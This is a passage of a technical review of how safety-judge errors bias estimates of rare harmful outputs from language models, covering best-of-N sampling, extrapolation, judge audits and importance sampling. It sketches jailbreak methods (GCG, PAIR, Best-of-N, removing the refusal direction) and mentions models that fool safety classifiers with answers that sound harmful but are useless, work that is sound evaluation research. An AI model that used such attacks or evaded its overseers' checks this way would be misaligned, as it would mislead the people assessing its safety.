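The share of flagged requests for this safe model would rise steadily with the number of draws, as it would if the judge were detecting real failures. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence of harm unless f is known to be well below 1/N for the responses being judged.

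Flags that appear late in sampling are the most likely to be wrong. Suppose one request gets harmful help in 1% of responses and another never does, and the false positive rate f is 10⁻⁴ for both. The first request will probably produce a flag within 100 draws, and that flag will almost certainly be right. The second may take thousands of draws to produce a flag, which will be wrong. Extra draws mostly add requests like the second to the total number flagged, so reviewers who can read only some of the flagged responses should start with the late ones.

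Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their programming tests. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, and their passing solutions were more likely to be false positives. When they penalized accepting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated computing as free. More attempts can't make a passing solution more likely to be correct, because the tests have the same gaps on every attempt.

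### Extrapolating from common events to rare ones

Some methods estimate the rate of a rare event without having to observe it often. They measure how frequently something happens where it is common, fit a curve, and extend the curve to the rare case. A floor of false positives can distort both the measurements used to fit the curve and the data used to check the prediction.

Feng and colleagues predict the share of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in N attempts. They make fewer attempts on each request, such as 100, and count how many the judge flags. They assume that success probabilities vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Under this assumption, the share of requests still without a success after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means many requests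 have success probabilities close to zero, so the remaining share shrinks slowly.

Using 100 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, the method predicted the success share at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The error was 12.04 points for a simpler method that assumes each request's observed success rate is exactly right. The reference values came from 10,000 attempts per request, labelled by the same judge, so this is good evidence that the method predicts judged successes.

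The long-run prediction depends on the requests that succeed least often, and false positives matter most for those requests. Suppose half the requests never get harmful help and the other half always get it within 100 attempts. The true success share then stays at 50%. If the judge also flags one harmless response in 10,000, the judged share will be about 50% after 100 attempts and 82% after 10,000. The first 100 attempts would barely reveal this error, because they would produce less than one false flag on average across the 80 or so requests that never succeed.

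Feng and colleagues describe a version of their model in which some requests have no chance of success, so the success share levels off below 100%. If the judge makes random errors on refusals, every request has some chance of being labeled a success, and the judged share keeps rising. Another version covers a stream that mixes harmful and ordinary prompts, and assumes that the judge never flags a response to an ordinary prompt. This may be nearly true, but ordinary prompts make up most of the traffic to a typical deployed product, so even a very low error rate on them could produce more flags than the harmful prompts do.

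Extrapolation can also magnify disagreements between judges. In one of Feng and colleagues' settings with Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% according to the HarmBench classifier and 88.0% according to GPT-4.1-mini with written rules. Based on the curves they fitted for each judge, reaching 99% would take about 4,000 attempts per request with the classifier and about 80,000, twenty times as many, with GPT-4.1-mini.

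Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies by extrapolating from blends of two models. One is the original, and the other is an altered copy that complies much more often because it lacks the internal direction associated with refusal. At each token they blend the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine token probabilities. As the original model's share of the blend increases, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line. They fit this line to blends that comply less than half the time and extend it to the unblended original.

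The test used HarmBench prompts for which the original model hadn't complied in 100 responses. The goal was to identify which of them would get at least one compliant response in 100,000. The method separated these prompts from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. GPT-5.4-mini judged compliance using the StrongREJECT rubric.

In this method, a low false-positive rate would distort the check more than the prediction. Suppose the true compliance rate is 10% for an equal blend and falls tenfold with each further tenth of the original model, reaching one in a million for the original itself. Suppose also that the judge flags one harmless response in 10,000 throughout. Pernice and Aranguri draw at most 100 responses per blend for the fit, so the line rests mainly on rates of 1% or more, which false flags barely change. The line would predict a rate near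 one in a million, which is correct for harmful compliance but 100 times lower than the judged probability. But 100,000 responses from the original model would almost certainly include a false flag, so the check would wrongly record the prompt as getting a compliant answer.

The prediction itself would be wrong if the judge flagged around 1% of harmless responses, because the measured rates would level off at about 1% and flatten the fitted line. It could also be wrong if false positives were concentrated in the blends. A model halfway between refusing and complying may well produce more half-helpful answers, which are hard to judge, and the fitted line would carry those errors into the estimate for the original model. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight-line relationship is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

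In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to predict the largest elicitation probability in a much larger set. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour. They take the ten largest probabilities in the small set, transform each as −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the transformed values and the logarithm of the share of prompts with higher probabilities. They then extend the line to make the prediction. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

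In most of their misuse experiments, they chose a specific sentence containing the harmful information and calculated its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, without a judge. A refusal can't be miscounted as a hit, but the event is very narrow because the model could give the same information in other words. They also tried counting any response that contained a chosen keyword. That event is broader, but it could include a safety warning that mentions the keyword.

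Angell and colleagues suggest using their judged probabilities in this kind of forecast instead. A floor far below the ten largest values would then make little difference to the predicted maximum. But if all ten values were at the floor, they would be almost equal, so the fitted line would predict no extra risk from adding more prompts, and the forecast would miss any dangerous prompts outside the sample. If false positives vary between prompts, picking the ten highest judged probabilities favours prompts on which the judge often errs.

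Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts receives one response. This is one minus the product of (1 − p) over all the prompts, where p is the probability that the response to a given prompt is judged a failure, so even very small false-positive rates add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one in a million harmless responses to every prompt, the forecast chance of at least one failure over a million prompts would be 63% for a model that never did any harm.

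## How often safety judges are wrong on the outputs they flag

When people read the outputs a safety judge has flagged, they often disagree with 40% or more of the flags. Most of the evidence comes from tests of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The figures may not apply to a model answering plain requests, but they give some idea of how reliable a flag is as evidence of harm and which outputs judges most often get wrong.

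### An audit of 6,642 flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four open models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B) on 100 harmful requests drawn at random from the 400 in the HarmBench benchmark. The models received the requests both as written and through four attacks. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, and GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores to guide the same search. PAIR has a second language model reword the request. Best-of-N scrambles the request's characters at random, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

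People labelled 6,642 responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged. They rated each one from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. A response could get a 3 for giving some relevant information with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions.

Because StrongREJECT had flagged all of these responses, the share that people called harmful is its precision on this collection. The published figures conflict. The paper gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but by those counts 22% were harmful and 78% harmless. It also reports that the number of responses falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. If that is true at every step, the top three scores, which count as harmful, can make up at most 60% of the total, so the counts are probably right and the precision was about 22%.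 The paper also calls the two groups "relatively balanced", which a 78/22 split is not, whichever group is larger.

The judge's precision was 22%, so nearly four in five of its flags were wrong. This figure is an average over a mix that the researchers designed, with at least 105 labelled responses for each pairing of attack and model. In the comparison they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after they adjusted for the judge's precision.

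### Other judges on the same outputs

The researchers then ran four other judges, all from 2024 (the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge), on 2,746 of the labelled responses. This subset had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each pairing of attack and model, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to the plain requests and on 58% of Gemma-27-B's.

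A judge that scores harmful responses higher than harmless ones can still have low accuracy if its cutoff is in the wrong place. To test for this, the researchers computed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that guesses. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cutoff would have made JailJudge reliable on those responses.

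These results cover only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, so they don't show that the judges guess at random on everything. That filtering had removed nearly all the refusals, which are the easy cases. StrongREJECT itself would score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, because it flagged every response in it. Any judge that works similarly will also score close to 50%, however well it does on ordinary outputs.

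In the running example, suppose a second judge flags exactly the same responses as the first. It would be right on 99.998% of all 100 million responses, but on only half of a balanced sample of 200 harmful and 200 garbled responses drawn from those it flagged.

The audit therefore measures StrongREJECT's precision and how well the other judges tell its correct flags from its mistakes. It doesn't measure the other judges' precision on outputs they would have flagged themselves, or any judge's misses among the outputs StrongREJECT did not flag. Still, using one of these four judges to filter StrongREJECT's flags would have helped little.

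The labellers scored whether the model complied, not whether its help would work, so the judge's precision would probably be lower still for an evaluator concerned with usable help. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes models that fool safety classifiers with answers that sound harmful but are useless.

### Judges that share their mistakes

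Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the four judges' agreement with their accuracy on each of the 100 requests. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

Another test measured the fourth judge's accuracy on responses that the other three had all mislabelled. Judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these responses. If the judges' mistakes were independent, their accuracy would have been about the same as usual. Counting a response only when every judge flags it would remove the mistakes that only one judge makes but keep the ones they share.

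The filtering probably makes this problem look worse than it would on ordinary outputs. A harmless response entered the audit only if StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged it, and similar judges may well make the same mistake. But when evaluators want a second opinion, it is usually on flagged responses.

The researchers suggest dropping the requests that judges handle badly. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. They chose those requests based on the judges' accuracy on the same data, so the improvement may be smaller on new responses.

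Dropping requests also changes what an evaluation covers. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), LLM judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit content such as violence. A benchmark limited to requests that are easy to judge could exclude much of the harm that judges tend to get wrong.

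### Single answers and repeated samples

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) made a smaller check of the same judge and found higher precision. Two people labelled 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, following the guidelines that Souly and colleagues wrote for human raters. The flags were right 59% of the time in runs where the target model gave a single answer at temperature 0. The other responses came from runs with many samples in which the judge had flagged only one. Beyer and colleagues chose these because a lone flag seemed especially likely to be a mistake, but 54% were right. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance could easily explain the difference.

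They then corrected their success rates for false positives. For GCG against Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 32% to 25% with one answer per request, but only from 65% to 62% with 50 answers. They concluded that false positives often inflate the success rate less with repeated sampling than with single answers.

The corrected rates for single answers don't match the stated precision. Multiplying 32% by 0.59 gives 19%, not 25%, and the published rates imply a precision of about 79%. If the correction for 50 samples used a similarly high precision, those rates should also be lower, by an amount that depends on how many flags each request received, so the exact size of the contrast is uncertain.

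*A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes many false positives to heavy sampling, while Beyer and colleagues find that sampling makes success rates more trustworthy. Both can be true, because precision is measured per output and success rate per request. A vulnerable request may produce several flagged outputs in 50 samples, and only one of those flags has to be right for the request to be a real success. If each flag has a 54% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right rises from 54% for one flag, the most a single sample can produce, to 79% for two and 98% for five.

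Best-of-N is different because it keeps trying requests that the model almost always refuses. It may produce only one or two flagged outputs in 10,000 attempts, and these flags are the most likely to be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Several flags on responses to the same request are weaker evidence if the judge makes the same mistake each time. For example, a model might begin 40 of 50 answers with an eager promise to help and then give nothing useful. A judge that mistakes the promise for help would be wrong 40 times, yet the calculation above would treat those 40 flags as nearly conclusive. Judge accuracy varied considerably between requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so such clusters of mistakes seem likely.

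Beyer and colleagues call their corrected rates a conservative lower bound because the correction ignores harmful outputs the judge missed. But the corrected rates could still be too high if the judge's false flags cluster within runs. The human labels can't be used to check for this, because all the labelled responses from repeated sampling came from runs with a single flag.

The same judge had a precision of 59% in one audit and apparently 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a gap that is harder to explain. Both audits used 100 HarmBench requests, and their models and attacks overlap. The labelling rule is an unlikely cause, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any compliance as harmful, which should have raised the precision. A more likely cause is that it included Best-of-N and repeated sampling of the plain requests, which may go through far more responses for each one the judge flags.

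### Why mistakes gather among the highest scores

In both audits, people read only the outputs that a judge had selected. Selecting outputs with high scores favours harmful ones, but also harmless ones that the judge scores too highly.

Suppose a judge's score is the true harmfulness of a response plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. Then, on average, half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is error. A response that scores four points above the mean will be about two points above it in true harmfulness. If true harmfulness varies less than the error does, the error makes up a larger share. A model that almost always refuses is an extreme case. The running example has such a model, and five in six flags are wrong.

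Picking the best of several outputs makes the selection stronger. In the test where 31 of 50 Vicuna responses only translated the request, a scoring model had already chosen each response from attempts in four languages, so Nguyen and colleagues were reading atypical outputs. They argue that researchers should validate the complete procedure, including how it selects among responses, because a judge that does well on separate outputs may do much worse on those a search finds.

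It is unclear whether an attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, as GCG-REINFORCE does, also comes to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG-REINFORCE mainly made refusals rarer. For most models, it hardly changed the share of the remaining answers that StrongREJECT scored as harmful. They expected a stronger effect when they guided the attack with StrongREJECT itself, but the results were similar. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, neither the judges' scores nor the human ratings rose consistently as attacks progressed, although the human ratings cover only flagged responses.

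An attack can also cause false positives without exploiting a particular weakness in the judge. When it suppresses refusals, it replaces responses that are easy to judge with partly compliant ones that are much harder to judge.

### Audits of newer judges

The judges in these two audits are fine-tuned models from 2024, and many evaluators now use newer general-purpose LLMs. Human-checked audits from 2026 give mixed results. They mostly use ordinary samples of responses to harmful requests, rather than outputs that a judge flagged among thousands of attempts, so they probably test judges under easier conditions than rare-event estimation does.

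*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) audited an older classifier, WildGuard. Two people labelled responses from twelve models without knowing which model had written each response or what the judge had decided, then settled their 227 disagreements together. They deliberately included many responses on which two judges disagreed, and weighted the results to correct for this. WildGuard's accuracy was at least 78% for every model, but its precision was only 58% on jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset and 60% on jailbreaks that people had written for HarmBench. A judge can therefore score well on accuracy even when about two in five of its flags on the same responses are wrong.

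Precision can also be much higher. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses from the HarmBench classifier's own validation set. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% and caught 97.4% of the harmful responses. The same classifier did no better than chance on some of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so its validation results are a poor guide to how it will perform on outputs that another judge has selected. Three small general-purpose LLMs had precision between 81% and 94% but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses.

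*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports the most favourable result for a recent LLM judge. It used Claude to judge responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. One person labelled 185 of the responses without seeing Claude's labels. Their agreement with Claude on unsafe compliance had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a strong result, but it relies on a single annotator.

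In the same study, Claude and GPT-4o agreed on 95.2% of another 250 responses, but their kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.67 because most of the responses were safe.

Results are worse on contested responses. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 responses, favouring those on which automatic judges had disagreed. Even after discussing their own disagreements, they classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant. GPT-4o matched their labels on 103 of the other 132 (78%), and the older Llama Guard on 102 (77%). These figures understate ordinary accuracy because the sample favoured hard cases. But almost half the responses had no clear yes-or-no label, which a better judge wouldn't change.

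Two judges can agree on most responses and still disagree on many of the ones flagged as unsafe. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model gave the same label to 361 of 400 responses, but the DeepSeek judge confirmed only 36 of Llama Guard's 62 flags. It also confirmed only 58% of the 252 cases in which Llama Guard recorded a change from an unsafe answer to a safe one after safety training. No person labelled these responses, so we don't know which judge was right.

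In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) compared eight LLM judges on the same responses. She combined 100 harmful requests with nine styles of jailbreak and sent the resulting 900 prompts to two models. Each judge labelled every response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. Four people also labelled small samples under a slightly different scheme, and she weighted their labels to represent all 900 responses. The table gives the share of responses that the human annotators and five of the judges labelled as compliance.

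| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B's responses | Gemma-3-12B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| Human annotators (estimate) | 27.1% | 28.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of Gemma-3-12B's responses as compliant, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of them because most were clear refusals. It labelled most of the responses that Gemini labelled as compliant as evasions. Many of the jailbreaks asked for harmful content as fiction or history, and the rubric described evasive answers as ones that deflect into fiction or educational overviews. Bin Safi suggests that the smaller judges judged the responses by this surface style and missed the harmful detail.

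The larger and newer judges came closer to the human estimates but stayed below them. The human samples are only as informative as about 59 and 33 random responses, so the estimates have margins of error of roughly 11 and 15 percentage points. The totals don't show any judge's precision, since false positives and misses can cancel. But the gap between 1% and 27% is far too large for sampling error to explain. An evaluator who replaces an over-flagging classifier with a small general-purpose LLM may therefore exchange false positives for misses, which reading the flagged outputs won't reveal.

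## Importance sampling with an imperfect judge

Importance sampling makes rare flags common enough to count, but it doesn't correct the judge's false positives or misses. It can also leave the misses just as hard to find, since evaluators usually choose a proposal distribution because it produces outputs that the judge flags.

### What the weights correct

Let M(x) be the probability that the target model gives response x, and let q(x) be the probability that the proposal gives it. Let J(x) be 1 if the judge flags x and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator draws n responses from the proposal and averages weight times verdict:

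estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) J(xᵢ), where w(x) = M(x)/q(x)

To find what this estimate equals on average, multiply each possible response's contribution by the chance of drawing it, and add up the results:

Σ q(x) × [M(x)/q(x)] × J(x) = Σ M(x) J(x) = p

The proposal cancels out, so p depends only on the target model and the judge. It includes the full probability M(x) of each harmless response that the judge wrongly flags, and it omits the harmful responses that the judge misses. A better proposal reduces the scatter of the estimate around p but doesn't bring p closer to π.

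The cancellation works only if the proposal can produce every flagged response that the target model can. Angell and colleagues set a stronger condition, that the proposal can produce every response the target model can, flagged or not. Yang and colleagues give the weaker condition, which is sufficient. Under it, a proposal that never produces a missed harmful response still gives an unbiased estimate of p, but its samples would be useless for measuring the missed mass, even if people labelled all of them perfectly.

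For models that reason before answering, Angell and colleagues suggest calculating the importance weight from the reasoning and the answer together, but the judge may read only the answer. Dangerous instructions that appear only in the reasoning would then not be counted as part of the event, whichever proposal distribution is used.

### The ideal proposal

The proposal with the least scatter is the target model conditioned on the judged event:

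q*(x) = M(x) J(x) / p

The ideal proposal distribution drops every response that the judge doesn't flag and keeps the flagged ones in their original proportions. Every response drawn from it has weight p, the probability that the judge flags a response, so a single sample would give p exactly. Nobody can sample from this distribution in practice, but methods are designed to approximate it.

False positives make up a/p of the ideal proposal, the same share as in the target model's own flagged outputs. In the running example, five in six samples from this proposal would be garbled text and one in six would be real help that the judge flags. None would be the kind of harmful response that the judge misses, which accounts for 80% of the harm. The closer a proposal comes to this ideal, the less its samples can reveal about the harmful responses the judge misses.

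### How evaluators build a proposal

For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues first find a "refusal direction" in the target model's internal activations. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other. They do this at many layers and token positions, and use another 32 requests of each kind to pick the direction whose removal best stops the model refusing without otherwise changing it much. Removing the whole direction produces many harmful responses, but these may be unlike the ones the target model would give, so the importance weights vary widely. Angell and colleagues therefore often remove only part of the direction.

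One way to bring the steered model closer to the target model is to blend the two models' probabilities for each token. If the target model's share of the blend is α, no token can have a weight above 1/α. But a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so with α = 0.5 the limit for a 100-token response is 2¹⁰⁰, which is too high to be useful. Drawing a share α of whole responses from the target model would cap every response's weight at 1/α.

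In switching, the steered model writes the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest. The later tokens have the same probability under the proposal and the target model, so their probabilities cancel in the importance weight. Switching works well if a few compliant opening words are enough to make the target model continue helping.

That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the steering, the share of mixing, and the point at which to switch. Angell and colleagues draw responses using randomly chosen settings and then score each candidate setting φ by

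−(1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ) J(xᵢ) log q_φ(xᵢ)

where k is the number of responses and w(x) is the target model's probability divided by the probability under the random settings. The best candidate has the lowest score, which means that it gives high probability to flagged responses, especially those that are relatively likely under the target model. This is called the cross-entropy method. They apply it to 10% of the requests and use the winning settings for all of them.

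So the judge is used twice, first to choose the proposal and then to score the final samples. An unflagged response contributes zero to the score above, so producing harm that the judge misses does not raise a candidate's score. In the running example, garbled text would account for five sixths of the total weight in choosing the proposal.

For sycophancy and hallucination, the judge also helps make the steering vector. Angell and colleagues prompt the model to show or avoid the trait, keep the responses whose judge scores match the prompt, and use the difference in average activations between the two sets as the vector. If the judge gave low scores to a subtle form of flattery, that form would drop out of the positive examples and might remain among the negative ones.

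A proposal may still make harm that the judge misses more common, even though it wasn't selected to do so. Weakening the refusal direction could make every kind of harmful answer more likely, because the direction comes from lists of requests rather than from the judge's verdicts. But the selection step doesn't measure the effect on missed harm, and some kinds might barely increase. For example, a response that opens like a refusal and then explains the method "so that you can avoid it" may not depend much on the refusal direction.

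### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator builds a proposal for the running example and draws 500 responses from it. For simplicity, all responses of the same kind have the same weight.

| Kind of response | Probability under the target model | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Expected number in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but garbled, flagged | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 0.000033 | 150 |
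| Harmful, flagged | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 50 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 0.99998 | 0.599 | 1.67 | 299.5 |

With the judge's labels, importance sampling gives an accurate estimate of p, centred on 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a typical error of about 6%. Plain sampling would need about 26 million responses to match that accuracy.

Now suppose people label all 500 responses without error. The estimate is then unbiased for π, which is 10⁻⁵, but almost no run gives an estimate near that value. In about 61% of runs, the sample contains no response of the missed kind, and the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. In about 30%, it contains exactly one, which adds 0.008/500 and brings the estimate to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. In the remaining 9%, it contains two or more, and the estimate is at least 3.4 × 10⁻⁵.

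Most often, therefore, perfect labels make the estimate worse. They remove the false positives but add nothing for the misses, which leaves the estimate five times too low. The evaluator would have little reason to suspect this, because a 95% confidence interval from such a run would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is too low because the proposal makes flagged harm 50,000 times as common as under the target model, but missed harm only 125 times as common. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 64,000 human-labelled responses, far more than 500 but far fewer than the 10 million that plain sampling would need.

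How much this matters depends on how harmful an underestimate would be. Parulekar and Liu point out that importance sampling can miss a rare event entirely and return zero. Their proposed measure of estimation error stays finite in that case and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When they tested estimators of token probabilities, the ranking changed with this setting, and a method that tended to overestimate could rank first if underestimates were penalized heavily enough. For someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, an underestimate is usually the worse error, which is a good reason to worry about a procedure that comes out five times too low in most runs.

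Judge errors on common responses cause the opposite problem, an estimate that is far too high. A refusal has a weight of 1.67, so if the judge flags one refusal at random, that sample alone adds 1.67/500, or about 0.0033, to the estimate. This is about 280 times the correct p of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Suppose the judge makes this mistake on one call in 100,000. These random errors add the kind of floor described earlier, raising the judged probability to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. With plain sampling, the floor would appear gradually as the number of draws grew. With importance sampling, about 329 runs in 330 would contain no such error and give an estimate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, while the remaining run would give at least 0.0033. The average over many runs would be right, but any single run would either miss the floor or greatly overestimate it.

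If one flagged sample dominates the estimate, the evaluator should check its label before trusting the total. The evaluator should not automatically discard every heavily weighted sample, because some may be correctly labeled harmful responses of a kind that the proposal rarely produces.

### Why the weights can look healthy

Yang and colleagues split the variance of an importance-sampling estimate into two parts. Divided by the square of the true probability, it is

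(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the share of the proposal's samples that fall in the event. D measures how unevenly the proposal boosts different responses within the event, and it is zero if the proposal makes them all more likely by the same factor.

For the judged event in the worked example, r is 0.4. The part due to scarcity, (1 − r)/r, is 1.5, and the part due to unevenness, D/r, is 0.09. For the intended event, r is 0.101, the scarcity part is about 8.9, and the unevenness part is about 630. So when people relabel the samples, nearly all the error arises because the proposal boosts flagged harm and missed harm by different amounts.

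Evaluators often check for uneven weights by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. If a run contains 50 harmful responses, all flagged by the judge, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 50, the best possible result. Adding one harmful response that the judge missed lowers it to about 1.3. The check therefore reveals a problem only in runs that happen to include a missed response. Runs without one produce the estimates furthest below the true value, but they pass the check because their weights are equal.

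Yang and colleagues warn in general terms that the responses a proposal neglects can dominate the variance but are the least likely to appear in a sample. Roughly equal weights in a finite sample therefore don't guarantee that the proposal covers the whole event.

### Changing the event after sampling

Replacing the judge's labels with human ones changes the event after sampling. Definitions of harm also change over time, and Liu and colleagues warn that a proposal built for the old event may then fail. In their Corollary 2, an event A grows to include further responses C. The ideal proposal for A gives C zero probability, so its samples can never include responses from C, and reweighting them can't recover the missing probability.

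The corollary applies to the ideal proposal, but a steered language model gives almost any text some probability, so estimates from its samples can remain unbiased for the larger event. However, the responses that the larger event adds may be so rare under the proposal that most runs contain none, as in the 61% of runs above.

Removing the judge's false positives is much easier than adding the harmful responses it misses, because a proposal built for the judge produces many flagged responses but very few of the misses. If people read the 200 or so flagged responses in the worked example and remove the garbled ones, about 50 harmful responses remain. These give an estimate of t, the probability of flagged harm, with a typical error of about 13%.

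Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of a specialised proposal with weighted-ensemble sampling, the method outlined earlier. A small case shows its steps:

1. Start eight responses, each with weight 1/8, and have the target model extend each one by a few tokens.
2. Sort the unfinished responses into groups according to how likely they seem to end in the event. Suppose seven look harmless and one looks promising.
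3. Share the eight places between the groups, four each. The promising response fills its group's places with four copies, each with weight 1/32. For the other group, draw four times at random from the seven harmless-looking responses, and give each result a weight of 7/32.
4. Have the target model continue all eight separately, and repeat the sorting and copying at later checkpoints.
5. Score the finished responses and add up the weights of those that reach the cutoff.

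If one of the four copies ends in the event, the estimate is 1/32. With eight plain samples, the smallest nonzero estimate would be 1/8.

The copying doesn't introduce bias. A response with weight w, in a group with total weight W and n places, receives nw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the copies is still w.

The choice of groups does affect the scatter. A score for the first few words of a response is a poor predictor of how it will end, so Liu and colleagues first group responses by the target model's internal activations and switch to the score later. In one test, they estimated how often a small story-writing model produced a toxic story from a given opening. Grouping by the score throughout was less efficient than plain sampling, and the best version was only about twice as efficient.

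They used another story opening to test a change of event. The original event was a toxicity score of at least 5, and they lowered the cutoff in steps to 3 without drawing new samples. They compared their method with the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to guide generation towards the event. The table gives each method's error relative to about a million plain samples.

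| Method | Cutoff 5 (original) | Cutoff 4.5 | Cutoff 4 | Cutoff 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 7.5% | 16.0% | 37.3% | 60.9% |
| Steered proposal | 3.2% | 20.2% | 36.1% | 58.1% |
| Weighted ensemble (four versions) | 0.6–14.4% | 0.7–5.5% | 0.8–3.5% | 1.2–14.1% |

The estimates from both proposal-based methods fell further below the reference values as the event grew to include more stories. At a cutoff of 3, they found less than a third of the probability that changing the cutoff added. The small differences in the table mean little because the reference values are based on only 46 toxic stories at the original cutoff and 303 at the lowest, but noise in those values can't explain errors of 58% to 61%.

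This was a fairly small change to the event, since the cutoff moved but the scoring stayed the same. A story that scores 4 just misses the original cutoff, and a method that groups unfinished stories by score tends to keep such stories. Switching to a judge for a different kind of harm would be a harder test.

Weighted-ensemble sampling also depends on the judge. The judge's score determines which finished responses count as harmful and, in the later stages, which unfinished ones the method copies. If the judge misses a harmful response, the method groups it with refusals and makes no extra copies of it.

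Rescoring the same responses with human labels helps little if the sample contains none of the harmful responses the judge missed. Liu and colleagues used 14,336 responses per estimate in the story tests. That many plain samples from the running example's target model would have only about an 11% chance of including a missed harmful response. Weighted-ensemble sampling would probably do no better, because it gives fewer places to groups that look harmless.

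### Guiding the search and defining the event

In these methods, a classifier can guide the search by influencing which responses are common under the proposal. It can also define the event by determining which sampled responses count. The cross-entropy method uses the same judge for both, but this isn't mathematically necessary, because the derivation of the estimate holds for any proposal that covers the event.

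Yang and colleagues define the event by a yes-or-no rule but guide the search with a separate "surrogate", a score they can calculate from the model's token probabilities even when the event hasn't occurred. They adjust the target model's weights to raise the surrogate, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and they strengthen the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, they draw fresh responses and apply the yes-or-no rule.

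They give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate for the whole sequence would be hard to write, but a surrogate could reward just the delete command, which is a necessary part of it. The proposal would then produce many attempts by agents without the required permissions. The rule would count these as zero, so they would waste samples without biasing the estimate.

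A guide that misses part of the event causes more serious problems. If the surrogate rewarded only one form of the delete command, agents using other forms might become rarer under the proposal than under the target model. Those agents would have very large weights, and most runs would contain none of them. Yang and colleagues therefore want a guide that favours the whole event, even if it also favours much else. In preliminary experiments, their method still worked with surrogates that were too broad, although its error grew as the mismatch increased.

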